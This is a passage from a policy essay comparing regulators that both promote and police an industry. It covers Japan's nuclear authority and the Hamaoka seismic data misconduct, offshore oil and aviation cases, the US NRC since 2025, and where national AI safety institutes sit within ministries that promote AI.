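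A made-up example shows why the file looked sound. Suppose honest calculations for one kind of earthquake give waves averaging 1,000 gal, with a typical spread of 200. An engineer who prefers a wave of 850 runs the calculation a few hundred times and keeps 19 results that average about 850. The 850 wave is now the closest of the 20 to their average, as the company's method requires. A reviewer who checks the file will find no mistake in it, but one who runs 20 new calculations will get an average near 1,000 and know that something is wrong, because 20 honest results would average 850 or less only about once in 2,500 attempts.

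The NRA had not run its own calculations for Hamaoka. At a Diet committee on 24 November 2026, the Communist member Kotaro Tatsumi cited the lawyers' report as saying that the company had feared such a cross-check most, and that some of the misconduct would never have happened if the NRA had done one. Yamanaka answered that the NRA would not introduce cross-checks but was considering a rule that companies must keep important data traceable. Tatsumi's party newspaper, Akahata, describes the exchange in *規制委が独自解析を* (2026).

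With traceable records, reviewers could see all of the few hundred calculations, the order in which the engineer ran them, and that he had discarded most of them. But the company would still be keeping the records, and Chubu overwrote data while it was under investigation. Independent calculations would not depend on the company's honesty in that way, but they would require specialists and time from the NRA, which has been short of both, and would make its long reviews longer.

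The lawyers also listed weaknesses in the system that made misconduct hard to discover, according to a blog post about their report by Wakasugi, a software engineer. One was that few people in the company outside the responsible department understood the work well enough to challenge it.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021) distinguishes trust in people's competence from trust in their intentions. The Hamaoka case gives reason to trust the NRA's intentions, since the regulator pursued a large company whose restart the government wanted, but much less reason to trust its competence. The NRA had nine years to find out more but knew only what the company chose to show it, as NISA did with TEPCO's highest tsunami estimate.

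The authority also made mistakes in handling the aftermath. After the November session, the secretariat sent Tatsumi a chart from the lawyers' report that a staff member had redrawn with an AI tool because the original was blurred. The text on the redrawn chart was unreadable. A replacement labelled the vertical axis as acceleration when the original showed velocity, and the curves had changed shape. Yamanaka apologised to the Diet on 3 December, Akahata reported. Tatsumi also objected to Yamanaka's earlier statement that the misconduct had lowered the ground motion by 10 to 20 per cent, saying the figure came from a single case and was neither an average nor a maximum.

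The NRA had hoped to decide on a penalty by the summer of 2026, but by early December it had not announced one. Japanese media, cited by Xinhua, reported on 1 December that the secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely within the year. METI had already ordered Chubu on 6 November to submit a plan for improving its business. Chubu submitted the plan on 26 November and announced penalties for 13 people, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*.

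### The deadline that the NRA moved

While it was investigating Chubu, the NRA was also reconsidering the deadline it had enforced against Kyushu Electric. The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026) reported in February that 11 of 12 reactors had missed the deadline for their anti-terrorism facilities. Under the existing deadline, Onagawa 2, in north-eastern Japan, would have had to shut down in December 2026.

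Yamanaka argued that a regulator should not enforce rules that companies cannot follow however hard they try. He said the aim was to "improve the current situation, not deregulate". In April the commissioners agreed to count the five-year deadline for antiterrorism facilities from the start of a reactor's commercial operation, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline*, and in August they approved the change. Opponents said companies should finish the facilities before a reactor runs at all, and that the NRA was making a concession to companies with construction delays, according to Aliyeva's *Japan extends deadline for nuclear anti-terror facilities*.

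The NRA's argument has some merit. A deadline that almost every company misses may be unrealistic, and counting the time from approval of the construction plan penalised plants whose restart was held up for other reasons. But companies had complained about construction in 2019 too, and the NRA told them then that it was their problem.

The change also reduces safety, because every reactor can now operate for five years without the facility, which the NRA itself considers necessary protection. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, for example, restarted in January 2026. Under the old rule, it could have run for about three years and eight months before its deadline in September 2029. The new deadline of April 2031 allows about five years and three months.

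The NRA still requires unit 6 to stop if TEPCO has not finished the reactor's antiterrorism facility by April 2031, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*. TEPCO said in November 2026 that the facility for the neighbouring unit 7 would take at least another year because of labour shortages and other problems. If unit 6 is also late, the commissioners will have to decide, as they did in 2019, whether to enforce the deadline. This time they will be dealing with a much larger company and will already have moved the date twice.

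### Fifteen restarts and the plan for more

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was the fifteenth reactor to restart since the accident, out of 33 that remain operable. Once the NRA had lifted its fuel ban, the restart needed only the consent of Niigata's governor. The national government offered to pay for the evacuation roads around the plant and extended financial support to local authorities as far as 30 kilometres away, and TEPCO promised 100 billion yen for local businesses and jobs, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*. Niigata accepted these offers, and the governor agreed to the restart in November 2025.

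Separation is supposed to let METI promote a restart on that scale, arguing for it openly to a governor and paying for it, while the NRA decides whether the plant is safe. At NISA, by contrast, safety officials had asked companies to influence public meetings.

METI now wants new reactors as well. The energy plan of February 2025 called for nuclear power to supply about 20 per cent of Japan's electricity by fiscal 2040, up from 8.5 per cent in 2023. To keep that share as old reactors close, METI proposed in June 2026 to replace two to five of them by the 2040s and 11 to 14 in total by the 2050s. The ministry argued that investors and the industry's workforce need a long-term forecast (World Nuclear News, *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors*, 2026). The government announced the target for the 2040s in July, two months before Chubu withdrew its applications.

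## Whether separated regulators perform better: evidence across industries

The United States and Japan each split a regulator while also rewriting its rules, so neither case shows how much the split itself contributed. Carrigan tried to address this problem by comparing many US federal agencies. Evidence from other hazardous industries also helps, because governments there separated promotion from safety in different ways, sometimes without a disaster to prompt them.

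### A comparison of 144 American agencies

Between 2002 and 2008 President George W. Bush's budget office graded nearly every federal programme with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Half of each grade depended on whether the programme had met its goals, and Carrigan used only that half. He combined the scores of 1,062 programmes, weighted by spending, into a score from 0 to 100 for each of 144 agencies. The tool also recorded each programme's type, so he could identify the 38 agencies that ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

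| Kind of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |
| Both: regulatory programmes only | 38 | 49.0 |
| Both: other programmes only | 38 | 48.2 |

The mixed agencies scored nine points lower than the other agencies as a group. After Carrigan controlled for each agency's budget and its political leaning, which he took from a survey of experts, the gap was 9.5 points, about a fifth of the mixed agencies' average score. It was also 9.5 points when he compared agencies only with others in the same department. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a true gap of about 2 to 17 points.

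Critics of MMS and NISA would expect regulation to suffer most in a mixed agency. Carrigan found that mixed agencies did equally badly at regulation and at their other work, which he takes as evidence against the idea that they sacrifice regulation to their other duties. But in his averages, their regulatory programmes scored 14 points below those of agencies that only regulate, while their other programmes scored 8 points below those of agencies that do no regulating. Regulation may therefore have suffered more, although 11 pure regulators are too few to be sure.

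Goal ambiguity explained little of the gap. Carrigan measured ambiguity with a government survey that asked staff whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. About 29 per cent strongly agreed in the mixed agencies, against 32 per cent elsewhere. Allowing for ambiguity reduced the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2, or about 14 per cent, and made no difference in the comparison within departments. The survey question may be a poor measure, however, because a leasing officer and a rig inspector could each know exactly how their own work served the agency while their director did not know whose work should take priority when the two conflicted.

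Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, argues that agencies with more programmes do worse largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people. MMS was in that position when it leased the seabed to an oil company and inspected the company's rigs. An agency that regulates one industry and pays for research in another does not have this conflict, so it may gain much less from being split.

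### Why the gap does not show that splitting helps

Carrigan's 38 agencies are a broader group than those with a joint mandate as defined here. Some combine regulation with grants or research that promote no industry, and most have nothing to do with drilling or reactors. The scores also reflect White House examiners' judgments of whether programmes met their goals, not how many accidents happened, and the examiners may have had their own preferences. A shift in political leaning about as large as that from the Labor Department to the more conservative Interior Department was associated with an 11-point rise in the score, more than the gap between mixed and other agencies. Carrigan's estimates adjust for political leaning, but the size of this association suggests that the scores reflect more than performance.

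The more serious limit is that he could not follow agencies over time, because the budget office did not regrade every programme each year. Instead, he compared mixed agencies with other agencies that had different jobs. To know how a split would change a mixed agency, we would need to see the same agency before and after.

If Congress tends to combine duties that are hard to do apart, such as leasing a stretch of seabed and deciding how to drill it safely, a joint agency will score badly partly because its job is hard. After a split, each half will still have a hard job and will also have to coordinate with the other. Carrigan points to a bias in the opposite direction. If governments had already broken up the worst joint agencies, the survivors would make joint agencies look better than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Carrigan still defended joint agencies in some cases in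 his 2017 book.

### Britain after Piper Alpha

When fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, Britain's Department of Energy both licensed North Sea oilfields and inspected the platforms for safety. A government committee had reviewed this arrangement in 1980. Most members were content for the department to keep the safety work, but two trade unionists dissented, wanting to move it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated workplace safety on land.

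A department inspector visited Piper Alpha in June 1988, less than two weeks before the fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the department's inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. He recommended moving the work to HSE, and the government did so in April 1991.

Cullen also recommended a new kind of regulation, the safety case. The operator of each platform must identify how a major accident could happen and show how it controls those risks. It may not operate the platform until the regulator accepts the case. The regulations took effect in 1993. Britain therefore changed its regulator and its rules within about two years of each other, much as the United States did after Macondo, so we can't easily separate the effects of the two changes.

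Accident figures do not help much either. HSE started its national database of offshore oil and gas leaks in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there is no comparable series from the Department of Energy's time. Companies also reported offshore injuries under different rules until 1996. British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but such disasters were rare before 1988 too.

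HSE's conduct is better evidence. Between 2004 and 2007 it inspected about 100 offshore installations to see how well companies maintained the equipment that prevents major accidents, and it published its finding that maintenance was poor on many of them. The finding embarrassed an industry that paid the government a great deal of tax. It also showed that, more than ten years after the reform, companies with accepted safety cases were not always doing what those cases required.

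After Macondo, the European Union modeled a 2013 directive on Britain's arrangement. The directive requires member states to keep offshore safety regulation independent of licensing and economic development. Countries with fewer than six normally manned installations may opt out, presumably because a separate body for so few would cost too much and have too little to do.

### Norway's split without a disaster

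The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, founded in 1972, managed the country's oil resources and regulated offshore safety. Unlike the director of MMS, its head answered to two ministries, the oil ministry on resource matters and the ministry responsible for labour on safety matters. On 1 January 2004 the government moved the safety staff into a new Petroleum Safety Authority under the labour ministry.

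Norway made the split as part of a general reform of its inspectorates, not in response to an accident, so it did not come with alarm and emergency funding. Norway also has data from before and after the split. The directorate had begun an annual study of offshore risk a few years earlier, counting events that could lead to a disaster, such as gas leaks and loss of well control, and the new authority continued it.

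The number of leaks above a fixed size fell by more than half between 2002 and 2007, rose until about 2010 and then fell again. The split may explain the first fall, but it is at least as likely that the fall came from a joint campaign to halve the number of leaks, which the oil companies started in 2003, the year before the split. Neither explains the rise after 2007.

The staff and methods hardly changed. The authority's first head, Magne Ognedal, had led the directorate's safety division for many years. Cullen had drawn on Norwegian experience in 1990, when the directorate still did both jobs. Norway had therefore earned its reputation for good offshore regulation before the split, although the directorate's safety side already had its own minister.

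The new authority had failings too. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticised it for not checking closely enough whether companies had corrected the problems that inspectors found. The American GAO made similar criticisms of enforcement at BSEE, although neither regulator was responsible for leasing. Norway's split seems to have done no harm and may have done some good, but its record doesn't show a large effect.

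### The aviation regulator and the 737 MAX

A 1958 law made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Senior officials publicly vouched for the airline, although FAA staff had suggested three months earlier that it might need to be recertified. Critics blamed the FAA's two duties, and in October 1996 Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the agency's highest priority.

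Congress changed the wording of the law but not the organisation. The FAA stayed in the Transportation Department with the same staff, it still ran air traffic control, and the law still included a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. This was a much smaller change than Britain's or Norway's.

American airline safety then improved a great deal, but few people credit the 1996 change. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American airliner killed more than one passenger. One federal body compiles the accident figures using consistent definitions, so they are comparable over the whole period. But flying also became safer in other rich countries, and in the late 1990s the FAA and the industry set up a joint programme to find and remove the common causes of crashes.

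Two crashes of a new Boeing airliner, the 737 MAX, then showed how badly the reformed FAA could fail. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the flight controls repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

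Boeing had done much of the checking itself. American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to confirm, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the rules. An aircraft maker must write certification plans showing how it will prove that each part of the design is safe. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 plans to Boeing by November 2016. The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. It also cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees who did this checking reported feeling undue pressure.

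Delegation cannot explain the FAA's decisions between the crashes. Its own analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so.

The FAA's duty to promote aviation had ended more than 20 years earlier, so it cannot have been the immediate cause of the 737 MAX's failures. The agency's engineers depended on Boeing's knowledge, as NISA's had depended on TEPCO's. Congress wanted more delegation and expanded it in a law that Trump signed three weeks before the Lion Air crash. Supporters of separation can fairly reply that the FAA was never properly separated. But moving it out of the Transportation Department would not have given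 it more engineers who understood the software, and Boeing's employees would still have been checking Boeing's work.

Political attention can make the same agency much stricter. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month, which cost the company far more than a typical fine.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

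The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been separate from the government's nuclear development work since 1974. It formally remains separate, but the White House has taken much closer control of it since 2025.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their rules to the White House before making them final. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations. Government Executive (2025) reported that the order also required the commission to process licences faster and cut its workforce, although it could add staff for new reactors. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Stein adds that a member of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, reportedly expected the commission to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Energy Department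 had already approved.

The president's power to dismiss commissioners may now be secure. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member over policy and overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner*. More than two dozen agencies have similar protections. The case did not concern the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but that agency's commissioners can no longer rely on the precedent.

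*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One speaker said that Hanson's removal had a chilling effect throughout the agency and that commissioners might push back less against the White House. Another noted that Congress had built in safeguards besides the limit on dismissals, such as majority voting and Senate confirmation. A president who dismisses a commissioner still needs the Senate to confirm a replacement. As former officials, the speakers had reason to defend the agency, but one thought the changes could cause problems later without necessarily posing an immediate safety concern.

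| | In 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a commissioner | Only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, on the usual reading | Trump has removed one without showing such cause |
| Final word on a safety rule | The commissioners' vote | The commissioners' vote, after White House review |
| Expert committee on reactor safety | Reviews licence renewals and can recommend new rules | Due to lose both roles in February 2027 |
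| Staff | 2,957 in July | 2,477 in June |

The committee in the table is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published on 17 November will limit the committee to reviews the NRC considers legally required, unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supported the change. Stein, who is sympathetic to reform, had listed licence renewals among the reviews that the law requires.

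The staff figures come from a GAO report, as summarised in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the changes. According to the piece, only four of the people who left had been dismissed, and most of those GAO consulted were not worried about the commission's ability to ensure safety. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that many of those leaving were senior experts and that the loss was "unsustainable", according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts in 2027.

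The commission is also moving to ease its oversight. In March 2026 CNN reported on an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, though the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). In July the commission proposed replacing its requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. This proposal is one of 27 new sets of rules it is writing under Trump's order. In September two senior Democrats sent a letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), asking for the evidence behind the new rules.

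The Energy Department is starting to license some new reactors. A participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion warned that companies could then choose their regulator. The department works under its own orders, which the energy secretary can change at any time, and the NRC has lent it staff to do the reviews. Licensing by the department comes close to undoing the 1974 split for those reactors, because the department also exists to develop nuclear power.

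In October 2026 the commission issued its first major change to reactor rules under Trump's order, which lets companies reuse test results from Energy and Defense Department projects when they apply for a commercial licence. Opponents feared that it would weaken independent review. The commission replied that applicants must still meet every requirement and that it will judge the safety of each project itself (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026).

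The evidence so far is that the White House gained influence over a separate regulator's rules, staffing and membership without moving it into another department. This has not caused an accident, but weakening a regulator might take years to cause one.

### The case that safety-only regulators are too cautious

The pressure on the NRC draws on an old complaint that separating safety from promotion made nuclear power needlessly slow and expensive. Jack Devanney, a reactor designer who writes about the costs of nuclear power, argues that a safety-only regulator with the final say is "guaranteed stagnation", because its officials are blamed for accidents but get no credit when a new reactor provides cheap electricity or prevents deaths from coal smoke. He recalls an Indonesian regulator saying that coal's problems did not concern him because his job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible.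 Devanney would rather let the market balance safety against the benefits, with fixed compensation for anyone harmed. If the government must do it, he thinks one agency should weigh both the benefits and the harm.

This is the multitask problem in reverse. Officials responsible only for safety will neglect the goals that safety measures set back, just as officials responsible for lease sales may neglect safety. In Carrigan's model, a politician who cares enough about both goals may also prefer to give them to one agency.

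Devanney cites the history of three countries. The US Atomic Energy Commission oversaw some of the cheapest electricity ever generated, France built its reactors while its regulator sat inside the industry ministry, and Japan built about 60 reactors, averaging under four years each, while one ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Each country then separated promotion from regulation, and building slowed.

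The timing fits Devanney's argument poorly. French builders started no new reactor between 1991 and 2007, mainly because France already had enough, and its regulator did not become fully independent until 2006. American construction costs were already climbing steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s, under the joint commission, and utilities cancelled many orders in the 1970s as growth in demand for electricity slowed. The reactors Japan built so quickly included Fukushima Daiichi. After the accident there, Japan needed years to restart even a quarter of its fleet, and a participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion attributed the public's loss of confidence partly to the weak regulator. Devanney accepts that putting too little weight on safety can lead the public to reject a technology, but he doesn't apply the point to Japan.

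The NRC is also not a pure safety regulator. It has a duty to make the most of nuclear technology's contribution to the general welfare, and Stein notes that it may not withhold a licence from a reactor that meets its requirements. He does think it is slow. Since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules that they should settle in 18 to 60 days under their own procedures. He attributes some delays to commissioners who withhold their votes for political reasons, and giving the agency a duty to promote reactors would not stop them.

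Recent licensing suggests that a separate regulator can work faster. The NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, even after expanding to about 4,000 staff by 2010. In September 2026, without having merged with the Energy Department, it approved construction of the country's first BWRX-300, a small reactor. According to Freedom Bunker, that review took 14 months and finished four months ahead of schedule. The two times are not directly comparable because the Vogtle licence also covered operation, and nobody can yet tell whether the faster review was as thorough.

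Devanney is right that somebody has to weigh the downsides of caution. Congress can do that in public by deciding how safe a reactor must be compared with other sources of power, and by setting deadlines for the regulator's decisions. But deadlines can become an excuse for a thin review, as the 30-day limit on reviewing BP's plan did after the Macondo blowout.

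## Which ministries both promote AI and oversee its safety

Few governments have an AI regulator that resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Since late 2023, several have instead opened AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks but usually cannot license or ban the models. Most of these institutes belong to the ministry that funds and promotes the country's AI industry.

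The European Commission and South Korea's science ministry each promote AI and enforce a law on it. This gives them a joint mandate like that of MMS and NISA, which could refuse or stop some activities. In the United States, Britain, Japan and India, the ministry that promotes AI has a safety body that can only test and advise. China's main gatekeeper for AI is outside the ministries that develop the industry, but it is not a good example of an independent safety regulator.

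The last column of this table names the lowest official with authority over both jobs.

| Place | Promotion | Safety body and its work | Who appoints and funds it | Lowest official over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department: AI exports, chip subsidies | CAISSI, in Commerce's standards institute: tests, voluntary standards | Commerce; about $10 million a year | The centre's own director |
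| Britain | Science and technology department: computing power, data centres | AI Security Institute, in the same department: tests, research | The department; about $80 million a year | The technology secretary, at the highest |
| European Union | Commission's digital department: research grants, support for start-ups | AI Office, in the same department: enforces rules on general-purpose models | The Commission | The AI Office's director |
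| Japan | METI: computing subsidies for developers | AI Safety Institute, in an agency under METI: testing guides | Mainly METI | METI's minister, at the highest |
| South Korea | Science ministry: chips, national model contest | The ministry enforces the AI Basic Act; a safety institute does research and tests | The ministry, through a state research institute | The science minister, at the highest |
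| India | Electronics and IT ministry: IndiaAI Mission | IndiaAI Safety Institute: research with universities | The IndiaAI Mission | The mission's chief executive |
| China | Industry and science ministries, state planners | Cyberspace Administration: checks public AI services before launch | Party and central government | The top national leadership |

The next table lists powers specific to AI. Most of these governments can also act against an AI company under general laws on data, consumers or trade.

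| Place | Test models | Demand information | Fine | Stop or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | If the company agrees | No | No | No |
| Britain | If the company agrees | No | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Japan | If the company agrees | Companies should cooperate, with no penalty if they refuse | No | No |
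| South Korea | Companies assess themselves; officials can inspect | Yes | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| India | If the company agrees | No | No | No |
| China | Companies assess public services; officials review them | Yes | Under other laws | Yes |

### The US Commerce Department

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it wherever the law allows, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

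According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre serves as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and tests their models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

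Two further duties are promotional. The centre is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help the United States dominate international standards. Its staff may therefore test a company's model for dangers and also urge foreign governments to regulate that company less. NISA's officials had no such formal duty, though they did promotional work at public meetings.

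In the spring of 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements build on earlier partnerships that the centre renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The secretary sets the terms of the tests and also has the job of selling the tested products overseas. In July 2025 Trump told the secretary to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the exports as running "from chips to models to standards".

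Commerce also subsidises chipmakers. In October 2026 it signed letters of intent for up to $389 million in research awards to four companies (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies*, 2026). The awards are for energy semiconductors, so they are not AI promotion in a narrow sense, but the maximum sum is almost 39 times CAISI's annual budget. NIST also does some AI promotion itself. In August 2026 it announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up science with AI, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

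Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the department had hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026)). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, so the person in charge of the testers also runs an institute with promotional projects.

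By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Companies don't always want a weak tester, although voluntary testing places little burden on them.

Like BSEE, the centre depends on executive-branch decisions. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would at least make it harder to abolish.

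### The 30-day review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a second route for testing. Developers may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. In April Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software, which alarmed officials who had favoured a hands-off policy.

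The order gives most of this work to bodies that do not promote AI exports. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security lead the design of the review, while the commerce secretary is only consulted, through NIST. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the government will also help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, but that the order sets no criteria for this choice.

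Moving the review out of Commerce did not stop the aim of promoting the industry from influencing the decision. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days for the review. The White House cancelled a signing planned for May because of worries about innovation, and Trump said he feared the order would hurt the American lead over China. The final version cut the period to 30 days and ruled out any mandatory licence, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

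The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* combines promotion and security in both its title and its statement of purpose. In it, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's explainer *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Someone has to weigh those two views against each other, and in this case the president did.

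### Britain's science and technology department

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which employs its staff and sets its remit. The institute tests advanced models, often before release, and researches ways to make them safer. It works by agreement with the companies because no statute gives it access to their models or power over them. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

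The same department is also responsible for making Britain an attractive place to build AI. In January 2025 the government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan proposed increasing the state's AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more easily. It also recommended continued support for the safety institute, which Clifford evidently saw as an asset to the industry.

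In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both promotion and safety. The company would explore investing in British data centres and using its products in public services, and it would share more technical information with the institute. A minister who wants all of this from one company has a reason to keep relations friendly if the institute finds something wrong with the company's models. But the institute may also get better access because its parent department has something to offer.

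The clearest difference between the British institute and the American centre, CAISI, is funding. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, although the largest AI companies are American.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Union comes closest to having a full AI regulator, and it placed that regulator inside a department that also promotes AI. The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy (DG CONNECT). The office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other products build on. The Commission has been able to penalise the developers of these models since 2 August 2026.

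Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful ones, they must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the office has doubts about a model, it can proceed in steps:

1. It can request documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model.
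3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk.
4. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The office can fine companies that break the rules or refuse access, and the companies can challenge the fines in the EU's Court of Justice. Developers do not need a licence before release, so the office is more like an inspector who can close a running plant than a body that approves new ones.

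Other parts of the same office support AI research, robotics and start-ups. The department also backs "AI factories", publicly funded supercomputers that European companies can use to train models. One commissioner is responsible for the whole portfolio. The Act requires the national authorities that enforce its other rules to act independently and without bias, but it sets no similar requirement for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

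The Act provides some outside scrutiny. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk. The panel can make the office consider the risk, but the office decides what to do about it.

### Japan and METI

In Japan, METI, the ministry that lost responsibility for nuclear regulation in 2012, now has a role in both the promotion and the safety of AI. The country's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that METI supervises and largely funds. METI also subsidises computing for Japanese companies that develop their own large models, through a programme called GENIAC.

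The AI institute is only partly comparable to NISA. NISA administered licences, whereas the institute publishes guides on how to evaluate models and test them with simulated attacks, and works with similar bodies abroad. Several other ministries and the Cabinet Office also help run it.

Japan's parliament passed the country's main AI law in May 2025. Its title refers only to promoting the research, development and use of AI. The law created a headquarters above METI, made up of all cabinet ministers and chaired by the prime minister, to write a national AI plan. The headquarters' main legal purpose is promotion. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the law has no fines. The government can investigate and offer guidance if someone's use of AI violates people's rights, but no part of it can order a developer to withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

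### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title covers both the development of AI and the establishment of trust in it, and the Act gives most of the work on both to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry writes a plan for the industry every three years, buys advanced chips for Korean developers, and runs a contest in which selected companies receive computing power to build a national model.

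Under the same act, developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify and reduce risks throughout the models' lives and report the results to the ministry. The ministry can demand documents, inspect companies and order them to stop or correct violations. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, and the ministry promised companies a grace period of at least a year. The ministry also chooses the winners of the national contest, so it could end up investigating a company it selected.

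The South Korean ministry's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. It has no enforcement powers. Testing is therefore slightly separated from the officials who promote AI, but enforcement stays with the ministry itself, whereas the American reformers wanted to separate enforcement from promotion in offshore drilling.

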